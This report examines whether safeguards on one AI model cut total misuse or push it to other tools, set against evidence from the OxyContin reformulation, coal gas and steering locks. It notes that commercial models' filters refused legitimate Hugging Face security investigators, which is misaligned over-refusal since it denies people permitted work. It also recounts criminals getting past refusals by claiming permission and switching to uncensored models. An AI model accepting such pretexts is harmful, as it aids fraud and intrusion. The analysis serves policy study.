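# Displacement of AI misuse: when safeguards on one model reduce total harm and when they redirect it

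## What are product-level safeguards, and what is displacement?

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, were investigating a break-in and sent the attacker's recorded commands to leading commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran the analysis on the company's own machines with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download.

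A product-level safeguard is a protection that acts on only one model or service. Displacement occurs when someone blocked by such a safeguard takes a harmful attempt, such as a planned fraud or attack, to another model, tool or method. In a well-known precedent from drug policy, many users of the painkiller OxyContin moved to heroin after a 2010 reformulation made OxyContin harder to abuse.

### Hosted and open-weight models

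A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. The developer of a hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT keeps the weights private, and users send requests and get answers back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware, where the developer can't see how the model is used. Cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared a model to a helper in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Some companies control every interaction with the helper, while others offer one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

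The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that starts with models no outsider can use. It passes through models available only in an app, models that other programs can send requests to, and models that customers can fine-tune (train further on their own examples) without holding the weights. At the far end, developers publish the training data and code along with the weights. For misuse, the step that matters most is making the weights available to download.

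The developer of a hosted model can see what people ask it. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that in the summer of 2025 "hundreds" of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons, with most asking about poisons. Nobody could produce that figure for a downloaded model, because it runs on the user's computer, even without an internet connection, and the company that trained it receives no record of the requests.

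The developer of a hosted model can also change or withdraw it for everyone at once. If testers find a hole, the company can close it quickly, and users cannot opt out. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it cannot make people adopt that version or recall the copies already out. Websites that distribute models can delete a listing, which deters some people, but copies saved or reposted elsewhere stay in use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says that developers lose control when they publish the model.

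In practice, the two categories overlap. Many people use open-weight models through online services, and a service can add its own protections to the copy it runs or advertise that it has none. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Sophos found a service called Luciferus sold by subscription on a hacking forum. With such a service, a misuser needs neither a powerful computer nor the skill to set up a model. An uncontrolled substitute is a model or service that does a similar job and that no provider monitors or can withdraw.

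Many organisations want open weights for the same properties that worry safety teams. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Researchers can inspect an open-weight model closely, and small developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged that open weights carry distinct risks but argued that they also strengthen defenders and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the premise that either open or closed models are inherently better.

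### Where each safeguard acts

Refusal training happens before anyone uses the model. Developers give the model examples of the answers they want and have people rate its outputs. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it produces more of what the raters approved, such as refusals to give bomb-making instructions. Developers also collect known attacks and train the model to withstand them, but this work has no obvious end. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowdsourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

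A model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, so a downloaded copy still refuses, but whoever holds the weights can alter them until the refusals are gone. An uncensored model is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has removed in this way, or whose developer never trained it to refuse. Such models are easy to find. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 on Hugging Face that people had altered by one popular method, against about 600 in 2024, and CBS News later found more than 8,000 under the same label. These counts of listings don't measure how many people use the models or for what purposes, which include security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

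Filters are separate programs that check the requests going into a model and the answers coming out. They can block an exchange, alter it or flag it for review. Some send the request to another model, as when Anthropic routed cybersecurity questions put to its Claude Fable 5 model to an older one in July 2026, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against both accidental harm and misuse, though attackers can defeat them. Filters also have a weakness in a case like Hugging Face's, because they work on text and a defender's text can be identical to an attacker's.

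Identity checks assess the person before any request arrives. Trusted access schemes, for example, give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names two, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the break-in. But an identity check works only if the vetted customer is the one using the account. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes criminals who appeared to be using compromised company accounts.

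Account bans come last, because the provider must first detect misuse through monitoring. Some misuse is difficult to spot, especially when each request looks harmless on its own. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its other safeguards. A ban removes an account, but the person behind it still has the same intention and perhaps a second account.

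When a model's weights are open, the developer's identity checks, bans and any filters apply only to its own service. Someone who runs the model on their own computer faces only the safeguards trained into its parameters. Protection therefore depends heavily on tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives a user's changes to the model. Researchers have had some early success by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to provide once its refusals are removed.

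The decision to release a model is the developer's final chance to act. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen series without the weights. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has announced that it may withhold the weights of any model at or above a risk limit unless its own analysis documents a margin of safety. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* gives the policy's wording.

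### What a blocked misuser can do next

A misuser who meets a refusal can get past the safeguard and continue on the same product, give up, or switch to another product. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's security group Talos, draws on prompt logs that had been left exposed by mistake on criminals' own computers. Most actors in those logs got past a refusal just by claiming to have permission.

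Desistance means giving up. Every safeguard is meant to cause it, but it is very hard to document because a person who abandons a plan leaves no evidence.

Switching to another model is displacement, and the Talos files contain a clear example. A Spanish-speaking actor wanted to find weaknesses in small cryptocurrency applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The actor spent a long time trying to argue the first model past its safeguards. When that failed, the actor switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting operation went on to copy an application's database, with records of over 1,300 users.

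For some purposes, people blocked by one AI model can turn to a search engine, a hacking forum or a textbook instead of another model. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models when it comes to poisons and bioweapons. Because these alternatives exist, many analysts prefer to ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

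### Misuse on one product and total misuse

Total misuse is the harm done with all available models and tools together, and it can differ greatly from what one company observes. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 equally harmful attempts succeed on a hosted model each month, and a new safeguard stops 900 of them. The company would record a 90% fall in misuse of its model.

If 700 of the 900 blocked attempts end there and 200 succeed on another model, 300 successful attempts remain and total misuse falls by 70%. If only 100 end there and 800 succeed elsewhere, 900 remain and misuse falls by 10%. The company's figures are the same in both cases. These totals assume that every successful attempt does equal harm. If each of the 800 displaced attempts instead does 25% more harm than it would have done before, perhaps because nobody interrupts it, total harm rises to 1,100 units, up from 1,000.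 A weaker substitute model would reduce the harm from displaced attempts, and some would fail on it.

A developer usually cannot tell which of these cases it is in, because it sees requests stop whether a user has given up or switched to another product. A banned user who has returned under another name also appears to have stopped, at least until someone connects the accounts. Even on its own product, the developer counts only the misuse that its monitoring detects. If misusers learn to phrase their requests more innocently, recorded misuse can fall while actual misuse stays the same.

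Talos could follow an actor from one model to another because it had the actor's own files. Such evidence exists when criminals are careless, so the criminals it covers are not a random sample. Investigators can also start from the attacks. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. This is evidence that an open-weight model was misused, but not yet evidence of displacement. To establish displacement, investigators would need to know that the hackers had tried a protected model first, or had avoided one because they expected a refusal. Some may simply have preferred a cheap model they could run themselves.

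### Opportunistic and determined misusers

How often people switch depends heavily on who they are. Opportunistic misusers misuse a model when it is easy and put little effort into finding another way, while determined misusers have the motive, skill or money to look for a substitute when blocked. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction about removing models from download sites, which they consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users but a much smaller one to motivated actors.

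Determined actors are not always skilled. The Talos researchers found that skill largely decided how much an actor could achieve with AI. Experienced hackers built powerful tools, while novices ended up with programs that worked poorly and that they could not improve. But one of the least skilled people in the files, who was building a tool to knock websites offline, was also among the most persistent. This person kept pressing the same model long after it had begun to object, and by then it had already supplied the basic tool.

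The determination needed to switch also changes over time. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that removing a model's refusals used to take a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. Subscribing to a service like Luciferus takes even less effort. As switching gets easier, people who would once have given up may start to switch, even if they are no more committed to causing harm than before.

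Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, objects to the safeguards themselves. He regards AI models as tools that criminals will use as they use others, and he thinks a handful of companies should not decide what everyone else may ask. Even people who reject his conclusion have to deal with the fact that his software is available, but the existence of a substitute does not show that every blocked person will find it. The question for each kind of misuse and misuser is when a safeguard on one model reduces total misuse and when it mainly redirects it.

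## What happened after OxyContin was made harder to abuse?

OxyContin is a painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in the United States in 1996. Each pill contains oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, and releases it over 12 hours. The slow release let Purdue put far more oxycodone into one pill than other painkillers contained, but it worked only if the patient swallowed the pill whole. People could get the entire dose at once by chewing the pill, or by crushing or dissolving it and then snorting or injecting it.

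In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a version of OxyContin that was hard to break, crush or dissolve, and in August Purdue stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies. The old pills' share of OxyContin prescriptions fell from 7.4% in January 2011 to 0.6% that December, according to figures cited in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018).

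People could still misuse the new pill by swallowing more than prescribed. Some websites explained how to defeat its design by baking, freezing or soaking it, although the researchers Cicero and Ellis thought the effort would deter most users. Users could also turn to crushable oxycodone from other companies. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) reports that no other company made an abuse-deterrent oxycodone pill until 2016.

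Purdue had commercial reasons for changing its pill. In *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 80 internal company documents and concluded that Purdue first took up the idea to protect its patents and keep out a generic competitor. The company slowed the work after winning a patent case in 2006 and returned to it when new regulation seemed likely to favour the changed pill. This history helps explain why only Purdue's product changed, though it isn't evidence of whether the new pill reduced harm.

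### The comparison between states

Purdue changed the pill everywhere at once, so researchers had no unaffected states for comparison. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. In national surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people aged 12 or over who reported misusing OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in states where misuse had been most common, such as Rhode Island.

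Their basic model is a sum:

heroin deaths per 100,000 = state level + year level + (yearly coefficient × earlier OxyContin misuse) + error

The state level accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year level accounts for anything that affected the whole country, such as a general fall in heroin prices. The coefficient for each year measures how many more heroin deaths went with each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, relative to 2009. If the new pill had no effect on heroin deaths, this coefficient should have stayed near zero after 2010.

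The new pill succeeded in reducing misuse of OxyContin itself. Survey respondents reported about 40% less of it in 2014 than in 2010, and the rate dropped by nearly half in the states where it had been most common.

In 1982, the maker of Talwin, an earlier opioid painkiller, added an ingredient that blocked the high when people injected it. Arrests and emergency visits involving Talwin fell, and officials concluded that the change had worked. But DiMario and colleagues point out that cheaper heroin was becoming more widely available in the same years, and it is still unclear whether the new ingredient or the heroin caused the fall.

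Alpert and colleagues could also look at heroin deaths. Before 2010, there was almost no correlation between a state's OxyContin misuse and its heroin deaths. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been higher, and the gap widened in 2012 and 2013. In a version of the model that accounts for existing trends and other state drug policies, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013.

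The same extra percentage point was associated with a 0.8-point larger fall in OxyContin misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives the study's main result, 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of misuse that the new pill removed. A one-point reduction is large, equal to nearly all the OxyContin misuse in Rhode Island.

Alpert and colleagues also estimated how much of the national rise in heroin deaths was due to the reformulation. The heroin death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Their model predicted a rise of 21% in a state with no earlier OxyContin misuse, so they attributed as much as 80% of the national rise to the reformulation. Because no such state existed, the prediction is an extrapolation, and the 80% is better read as an upper estimate.

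They tested several other explanations. Florida was closing its "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids freely, at about the same time, but the result held when they left Florida out. Heroin prices, unemployment and house prices had not changed in a way that could account for the pattern. Cocaine deaths did not follow the same pattern. When they added earlier misuse of all painkillers to the statistical model, only OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths.

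The study found no net effect on total overdose deaths. Deaths from the group of opioids that includes oxycodone seem to have fallen somewhat, while deaths from heroin rose and deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl probably did too. The estimates for all drugs together lean towards an increase, but they are too imprecise to distinguish from zero and are also consistent with a modest fall. They show no sign of the large fall that people might have expected from the drop in OxyContin misuse.

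### How many people switched

Heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, so the number of deaths doesn't show how many people switched. Suppose, for illustration, that heroin kills its users at five times the rate. If one misuser in five moved to heroin and the other four gave up drugs, deaths would stay the same even though the number of misusers had fallen by 80%.

Alpert and colleagues had no state figures on heroin use, so they could not directly rule out that the extra deaths came from a few people who switched to heroin and were especially likely to die. They looked instead at admissions to publicly funded treatment for heroin. For each percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse, admissions in 2012 were up by about 51 per 100,000 people and deaths by about 1.7. This suggests a sizeable increase in the number of people using heroin.

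In a 2015 study by Cicero and Ellis, 153 OxyContin users in drug treatment described how they had responded to the new pill. A third (33%) had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third, or nearly a quarter of the whole sample, had switched to heroin. Only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. Most of the others presumably kept using OxyContin, either by swallowing it or by defeating the new design.

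This survey is the most direct evidence of displacement, because the people who switched reported it themselves. But the sample was small, and anyone who had given up drugs without help was unlikely to be in a treatment programme. The 3% figure therefore probably underestimates the share of all OxyContin users who stopped misusing drugs. The survey also provides no evidence about people who had misused the drug only occasionally, who might have found it easiest to stop.

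In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), which they summarised in a brief for the Cato Institute, Evans, Lieber and Power estimated the month when each national trend most likely changed direction. For heroin deaths, it was the month after the old pill was withdrawn. For oxycodone shipments and prescriptions, it was August 2010 or immediately afterwards. None of the seven other opioids tracked by the Drug Enforcement Administration turned downwards at that point, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely cause.

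They also sorted states into four groups by whether oxycodone use before 2010 and access to heroin were above or below the median. They estimated access from the earlier heroin death rate. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, but the trend changed most in states that were above the median on both measures. Total deaths from heroin and other opioids had not fallen, so heroin deaths appeared to have replaced prescription opioid deaths one for one.

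### What happened in the longer run

Such a measure could do badly at first and better later, once the people already dependent on the drug have switched, recovered or died. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, tested this by extending the same comparison between states to 2017 and found that the results got worse.

The NBER summary *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020) reports that heroin deaths rose first, immediately after 2010. From about 2013, deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl also rose faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. Cocaine deaths rose next, mostly among people who had also taken an opioid. Over the whole period, there was a net increase in overdose deaths in the more exposed states, whereas the earlier study had found no clear change.

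Powell and Pacula argue that the new pill enlarged the illegal drug market. Former OxyContin users began buying from heroin dealers, and the larger market then developed in ways that harmed people beyond those who had switched. If they are right, the harm from displacement can keep growing after the switching ends. However, they infer this from patterns of deaths. States also had more time to diverge for other reasons by 2017 than by 2013, so the later results are weaker evidence about the pill than the sudden change in 2011. Earlier misuse of other painkillers did not predict the growth in deaths, which supports their explanation.

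Researchers have since looked for effects beyond overdoses. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, used the same differences between states with data up to 2019. They found that drug arrests and motor vehicle theft rose in the more exposed states, and they suggest that some people stole to pay for a continuing heroin habit. Their conclusions rest on only these two outcomes, but they also examined many others, including burglary, larceny, child maltreatment and the use of food pantries. With that many tests, one or two effects may appear by chance, so this is weaker evidence than the work on heroin deaths.

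### The dispute over the cause

Some researchers doubt that the new pill caused the heroin epidemic, because heroin use was already growing. A 2016 review by Compton and colleagues made this argument, and *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence on cause as limited and mixed. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths began to edge up in 2007, but reply that an earlier, slower rise does not explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010. This is a good argument against the claim that the pill had no effect, but the pill could still have sped up something that would have happened anyway.

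Zhang and Guth raise a more serious problem. Earlier researchers could see how much oxycodone each state received but not which company made it, and many assumed that most of it was OxyContin. OxyContin did make up 68% of oxycodone by weight in 2002, but Purdue lost its patent in 2004 and generic versions took over much of the market. *The Washington Post* later won access in court to the DEA's record of every pain pill sold, which Zhang and Guth used to calculate that OxyContin was only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength.

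They then repeated the comparison for 379 metropolitan areas, measuring each area's earlier exposure to OxyContin and to generic oxycodone separately. In areas with high OxyContin exposure, OxyContin sales fell by an extra 15.1 units per person after the change (one unit is equal in strength to one milligram of morphine). Generic oxycodone sales rose by an extra 10.3 units. So about 68% of the lost sales seem to have gone to a nearly identical drug that people could still crush. A second method gave an estimate of 55%.

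Zhang and Guth found no overall effect of the new pill on deaths from heroin or other opioids. When they grouped areas by how far OxyContin sales had dropped, heroin deaths grew at about the same rate in every group. When they left generic oxycodone out of the analysis, OxyContin appeared to drive heroin deaths, as in the earlier studies. They concluded that those studies had attributed to OxyContin an effect that came mainly from generics, because people in the same places tended to misuse both.

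This criticism points to a gap in the earlier work, whose checks cannot separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone. Alpert and colleagues controlled for misuse of painkillers in general, but that category includes many drugs besides generic oxycodone. They also checked their result with oxycodone supply figures, but those combined OxyContin with generic oxycodone, as did the total consumption figures that Evans, Lieber and Power used.

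Zhang and Guth's evidence also has weaknesses. No survey measured generic oxycodone misuse directly, so they used a question about Percocet and two other brands, because users often call generic pills "Percs". OxyContin misuse and generic misuse were so closely correlated that their effects are hard to tell apart, and the effect of generics was not statistically significant either in the main analysis of heroin deaths. When Zhang and Guth measured OxyContin misuse over the past year, as Alpert and colleagues had, they found a link with heroin deaths at the state level. They consider this comparison unfair because the only figure available for generics was for lifetime misuse.

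They also concede that some OxyContin users may have switched to heroin. They reject the idea that the new pill was the sole cause of the epidemic, but Alpert and colleagues did not claim that it was. The remaining disagreement is about how much the new pill contributed. On the present evidence, it probably moved some people to heroin, but the 80% figure is not established.

Evidence from West Virginia points to a broader cause, the decline in prescription opioid shipments overall. In *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) examined 9,419 opioid deaths in the state between 2005 and 2020 to find which event best explained the shift from deaths involving prescription opioids to deaths involving heroin and fentanyl. They fitted one model in which the trend turned after the OxyContin change and others in which it turned after shipments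 of prescription opioids peaked. The best-fitting model used the peak in the number of tablets shipped, in the third quarter of 2011. Most of those tablets were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone, another opioid.

The two dates are only a year apart, and a better fit for one does not rule out an effect from the other. But if Lundstrom and colleagues are right that the cause was a shrinking supply of all kinds of prescription opioids, then this much wider restriction also pushed people towards illegal drugs, and the displacement would be larger than the OxyContin change alone could have produced.

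The dispute therefore matters more for the history of the heroin epidemic than for whether misuse moved. Alpert and colleagues found that OxyContin users moved to heroin, and Zhang and Guth found that most of the lost sales went to generic oxycodone. Neither team found that total deaths fell. Where people went still affects how much harm followed, because switching to a similar pill adds less risk than starting to inject heroin.

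### New users and untreated demand

The strongest evidence in favor of the new pill concerns people who had not yet started misusing OxyContin. *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment*, a research review, describes a study in which new cases of OxyContin misuse among people aged 12 to 21 fell by half between 2010 and 2012. There was no similar fall for other prescription opioids, which suggests that the new pill, rather than a general loss of interest in painkillers, was responsible. It also means that some young people who would have started with OxyContin may have started with another pill instead.

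Alpert and colleagues thought that such measures might be more effective in the long run because they deter new misuse, especially in countries whose opioid problems were just beginning. Powell and Pacula's results up to 2017 count against an early benefit in the United States, but a later one is still possible because a teenager who never starts misusing opioids may avoid harm for decades. Zhang and Guth found another possible benefit in areas with heavy misuse of generic oxycodone, where OxyContin sales rose after the change, perhaps because doctors moved patients to the pill that was harder to misuse.

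Even if nobody had switched to other drugs, the new design could have prevented only some of the harm. When Canadian policymakers debated whether to require abuse-deterrent pills, both sides had evidence that such pills reduced snorting and injecting. But *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* recounts that most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve people snorting or injecting pills meant for swallowing, so making pills harder to crush could do little to prevent those deaths.

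The new pill made one product less useful to people dependent on opioids, but it did not treat their dependence. Cicero and Ellis concluded that as long as people want a drug, "that demand will be met in some way". According to Alpert and colleagues, American policy had focused mostly on restricting supply, with much less attention and money going to prevention and treatment. In 2014, four years after Purdue withdrew the old pill, nearly 2 million Americans were still misusing prescription opioids or dependent on them. Larger sums for prevention and treatment came only in 2016, when one law provided $1 billion and another $181 million a year.

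## What decides whether blocked misuse stops or moves?

After Purdue reformulated OxyContin to make it harder to abuse, some users found a way around the change, some gave up drugs, and others moved to generic pills or heroin. People blocked by a safeguard on an AI model can likewise get around it, give up, or switch to another model. The effect on total misuse depends on how many people do each and how much harm they do after switching.

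### The break-even point

The arithmetic below is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the research literature. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to product A. Of the harmful attempts that encounter it, a share *s* get through anyway, a share *d* end because the person gives up, and a share *x* move to a substitute, product B. These are the only possibilities, so *s* + *d* + *x* = 1. The average harm per attempt, counting both successful and failed attempts, is hA on product A and hB on product B.

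Before the safeguard, the average harm per attempt was hA. Afterwards it is *s* × hA + *x* × hB, because the attempts that people abandon do no harm. Total harm falls only if the new average is lower than hA, and rearranging gives the condition:

hB/hA < 1 + *d*/*x*

If as many people give up as switch, the right-hand side is 2, so total harm falls as long as an attempt on the substitute does less than twice the harm of an attempt on the original model. If nobody gives up, the right-hand side is 1, and any substitute more harmful than the original raises total harm. In this simple account, a safeguard can raise total harm only if the attempts that move become more harmful.

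The table works through two cases of 1,000 attempts, each doing one unit of harm before the safeguard.

| | Many give up, weak substitute | Few give up, more harmful substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Get through anyway (*s*) | 200 | 200 |
| Give up (*d*) | 500 | 50 |
| Switch (*x*) | 300 | 750 |
| Harm ratio, hB/hA | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Break-even ratio, 1 + *d*/*x* | 2.67 | 1.07 |
| Total harm afterwards | 200 + 180 = 380 | 200 + 900 = 1,100 |
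| Change in misuse of product A | down 80% | down 80% |
| Change in total harm | down 62% | up 10% |

The share of people who get through the safeguard affects how much total harm changes, but not whether it rises or falls, so it does not appear in the break-even condition. When the substitute is harmful enough for blocking to raise total harm, blocking more people raises it further. Suppose the developer in the right-hand column improves the safeguard until nobody gets through, and blocked people still switch 15 times as often as they give up. Total harm then rises by 12.5% instead of 10%.

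This account leaves out people the safeguard deters from trying, and counting them would improve the result. It also leaves out legitimate users who are refused, as Hugging Face's investigators were.

### Why averages mislead

Some misusers do far more harm than others. Suppose 900 casual misusers do one unit of harm each and 100 skilled ones do 50 each, for a total of 5,900. A new safeguard makes all the casual misusers give up, while all the skilled ones move to a substitute that serves them equally well. The number of misusers falls by 90%, but total harm falls by only about 15%, to 5,000.

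With *d* = 0.9 and *x* = 0.1, the break-even ratio is 10, but the margin is narrower than that suggests. The people who switched were causing 50 units of harm each before they moved, while hA, the average over everyone, is 5.9 units. The ratio therefore starts at about 8.5, even though the substitute is no more dangerous than the original. If the substitute made the skilled misusers 18% more harmful, the whole benefit would disappear.

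If the main danger is that AI will let unskilled people do what only experts could do before, most of the avoidable harm would come from the people most likely to give up when blocked. A developer therefore needs to know which users gave up, as well as how many.

### When people did not switch: coal gas in Britain

Even people with a strong motive do not always find another way when one method is blocked. The best-known evidence is British suicide figures. Household gas in Britain used to contain carbon monoxide, and in 1963 it accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers gradually removed the poison over the following years. Clark and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, when gas had almost disappeared as a cause. In most other European countries, suicides were rising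 during the same years.

Gas accounted for about 2,300 suicides in 1963, and the yearly total fell by about 2,000, so suicides by all other methods rose by fewer than 300. Even if switching from gas to other methods caused all of that rise, it replaced only about one gas death in nine. Switching may have been more common if something else was reducing suicides by other methods at the same time.

In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) examined the years up to 1971 and found that gas suicides fell in every age group and in both sexes as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. He doubted that better psychiatric services or voluntary organisations could explain this pattern. But suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly so in some groups.

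Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, later identified which groups had switched methods. Among women and younger men, a rise in drug overdoses partly offset the fall in gas deaths. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly and suicides by every other method fell, so something besides the removal of gas as a method was probably helping this group. Doctors prescribed dangerous medicines to older men more often than to younger men, so older men had an alternative. Gunnell and colleagues concluded that the effect of removing a method depends on how popular it was and on whether people have other methods they find acceptable.

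A safeguard can also reduce harm while the overall rate rises. In Scotland and the Netherlands, suicide rates rose as the gas supply became less toxic. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) compared each country's overall rate with its rate for all methods except gas, to see whether a general increase had masked the effect of the less toxic gas. Similarly, if AI-assisted fraud keeps growing after developers add safeguards, that growth alone does not show that the safeguards only moved it.

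Clarke and Mayhew argued from the British figures that blocking an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts. That conclusion is reasonable for acts that depend on a crisis, which may pass before the person finds another method. It is less convincing for acts done for money, because the person will probably still want money after one method is blocked.

### When only some products had locks: car theft

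In 1961 West Germany began to require anti-theft devices on new cars and on all but the slowest new motorcycles. Owners of vehicles already on the road had until the end of June 1962 to install them. Manufacturers chose a lock that stops a thief from steering the vehicle. Vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960, according to Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (1994).

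Some earlier accounts give a much larger fall of 63% for cars, but Webb explains that this is a mistake, because the 1960 figures included motorcycles and the 1963 figures did not. The police began to count cars separately only in 1963, so nobody can calculate the immediate effect on car theft.

Some of the theft seems to have moved to mopeds and motorcycles, which made up 70% of all stolen vehicles in West Germany by 1980. The rules did not cover the slowest mopeds, and a thief could wheel or carry away a light machine with its lock still on. In the 1980s, after West Germany made riders wear helmets, thefts of these machines fell sharply. Car theft did not rise again, although some thieves should have returned to cars if they had simply been looking for the easiest vehicle. Webb takes this as evidence that the locks had helped end a habit of car theft among young people.

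*Steering Column Locks and Car Theft* (Mayhew, Clarke and Hough, 1980) examines whether steering locks reduced theft or only changed its pattern, using a sample from London's police district. Manufacturers in Britain had agreed to fit the locks to new cars only, and by 1971 all new cars had them. Between 1969 and 1973, new cars' share of thefts in the sample fell from 20.9% to 5.1%. Over the same period, older cars' risk of theft nearly doubled, and total vehicle thefts nationwide rose by 42%.

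Vehicle theft in Britain had been rising since the 1960s, so the locks may not have caused any of the 42% increase. The general rise may also explain part of the extra risk to older cars, but the shift from new cars to old ones is hard to explain without displacement. A manufacturer that looked only at thefts of its newest models would have seen the locks succeed and missed the shift to older cars.

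The British results improved as drivers replaced their cars. In 1973 only 37% of cars in London had steering locks, and researchers expected the figure to reach 81% by 1980. From 1980 to 1990, the rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales rose by about a fifth, while the rate of theft from inside vehicles doubled. A growing share of stolen cars was never recovered, which suggests the locks had deterred joyriders more than professional thieves. A later British government review, *Reducing criminal opportunity*, credits the locks with curbing the rise in thefts.

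American evidence points the same way, though less clearly. In a 1974 survey, nearly 58% of cars on the road had steering locks, but only 45% of stolen cars did. Webb warns that older cars may be at greater risk for other reasons, such as where their owners park them. He also suggests that the locks worked faster in the United States than in Britain because Americans replaced their cars sooner.

### Covering every product at once

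The difference between West Germany and Britain shows the value of protecting every product at the same time. In the right-hand column of the table, 750 blocked attempts move to product B and total harm rises by 10%. If product B had an equally strong safeguard and misusers had no other product to turn to, only 150 of those 750 attempts would succeed. They would do 180 units of harm, bringing the total to 380, which is 62% below the starting point.

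A safeguard can therefore be valuable when all developers adopt it, even if it looks useless or harmful when only one does. But if the 600 people product B blocks can find a third model with no safeguard, most of the benefit disappears.

Old cars also wear out, so the supply of cars without locks in Britain shrank every year, even though nobody recalled them. A downloaded model does not wear out, and no government can make its owner add a safeguard as West Germany made drivers add locks. Old copies become less attractive as better models appear, but this helps only if the better models are protected.

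Safeguards can do some good even when only some models have them. A casual misuser may know of only three or four well-known chatbots and may stop looking once they all refuse. There is still little evidence on whether real misusers of AI behave this way.

### What criminologists have found

Criminologists use "displacement" for crime that moves to another place, time, target, method or type of offence. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. They found that displacement was the exception and that, when it happened, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

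The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that evaluators made 572 tests for crime displacement and observed it in 26% of them. In 27%, they observed the opposite: crime also fell among places or targets that the measure did not protect, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Diffusion can happen because offenders do not know how far a new measure extends, or because they decide that the crime is no longer worth the effort.

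The same could happen with AI. Someone banned by one company might assume that every other company is watching too. The effect would probably be fragile, because a single request to an uncensored model would disprove that assumption.

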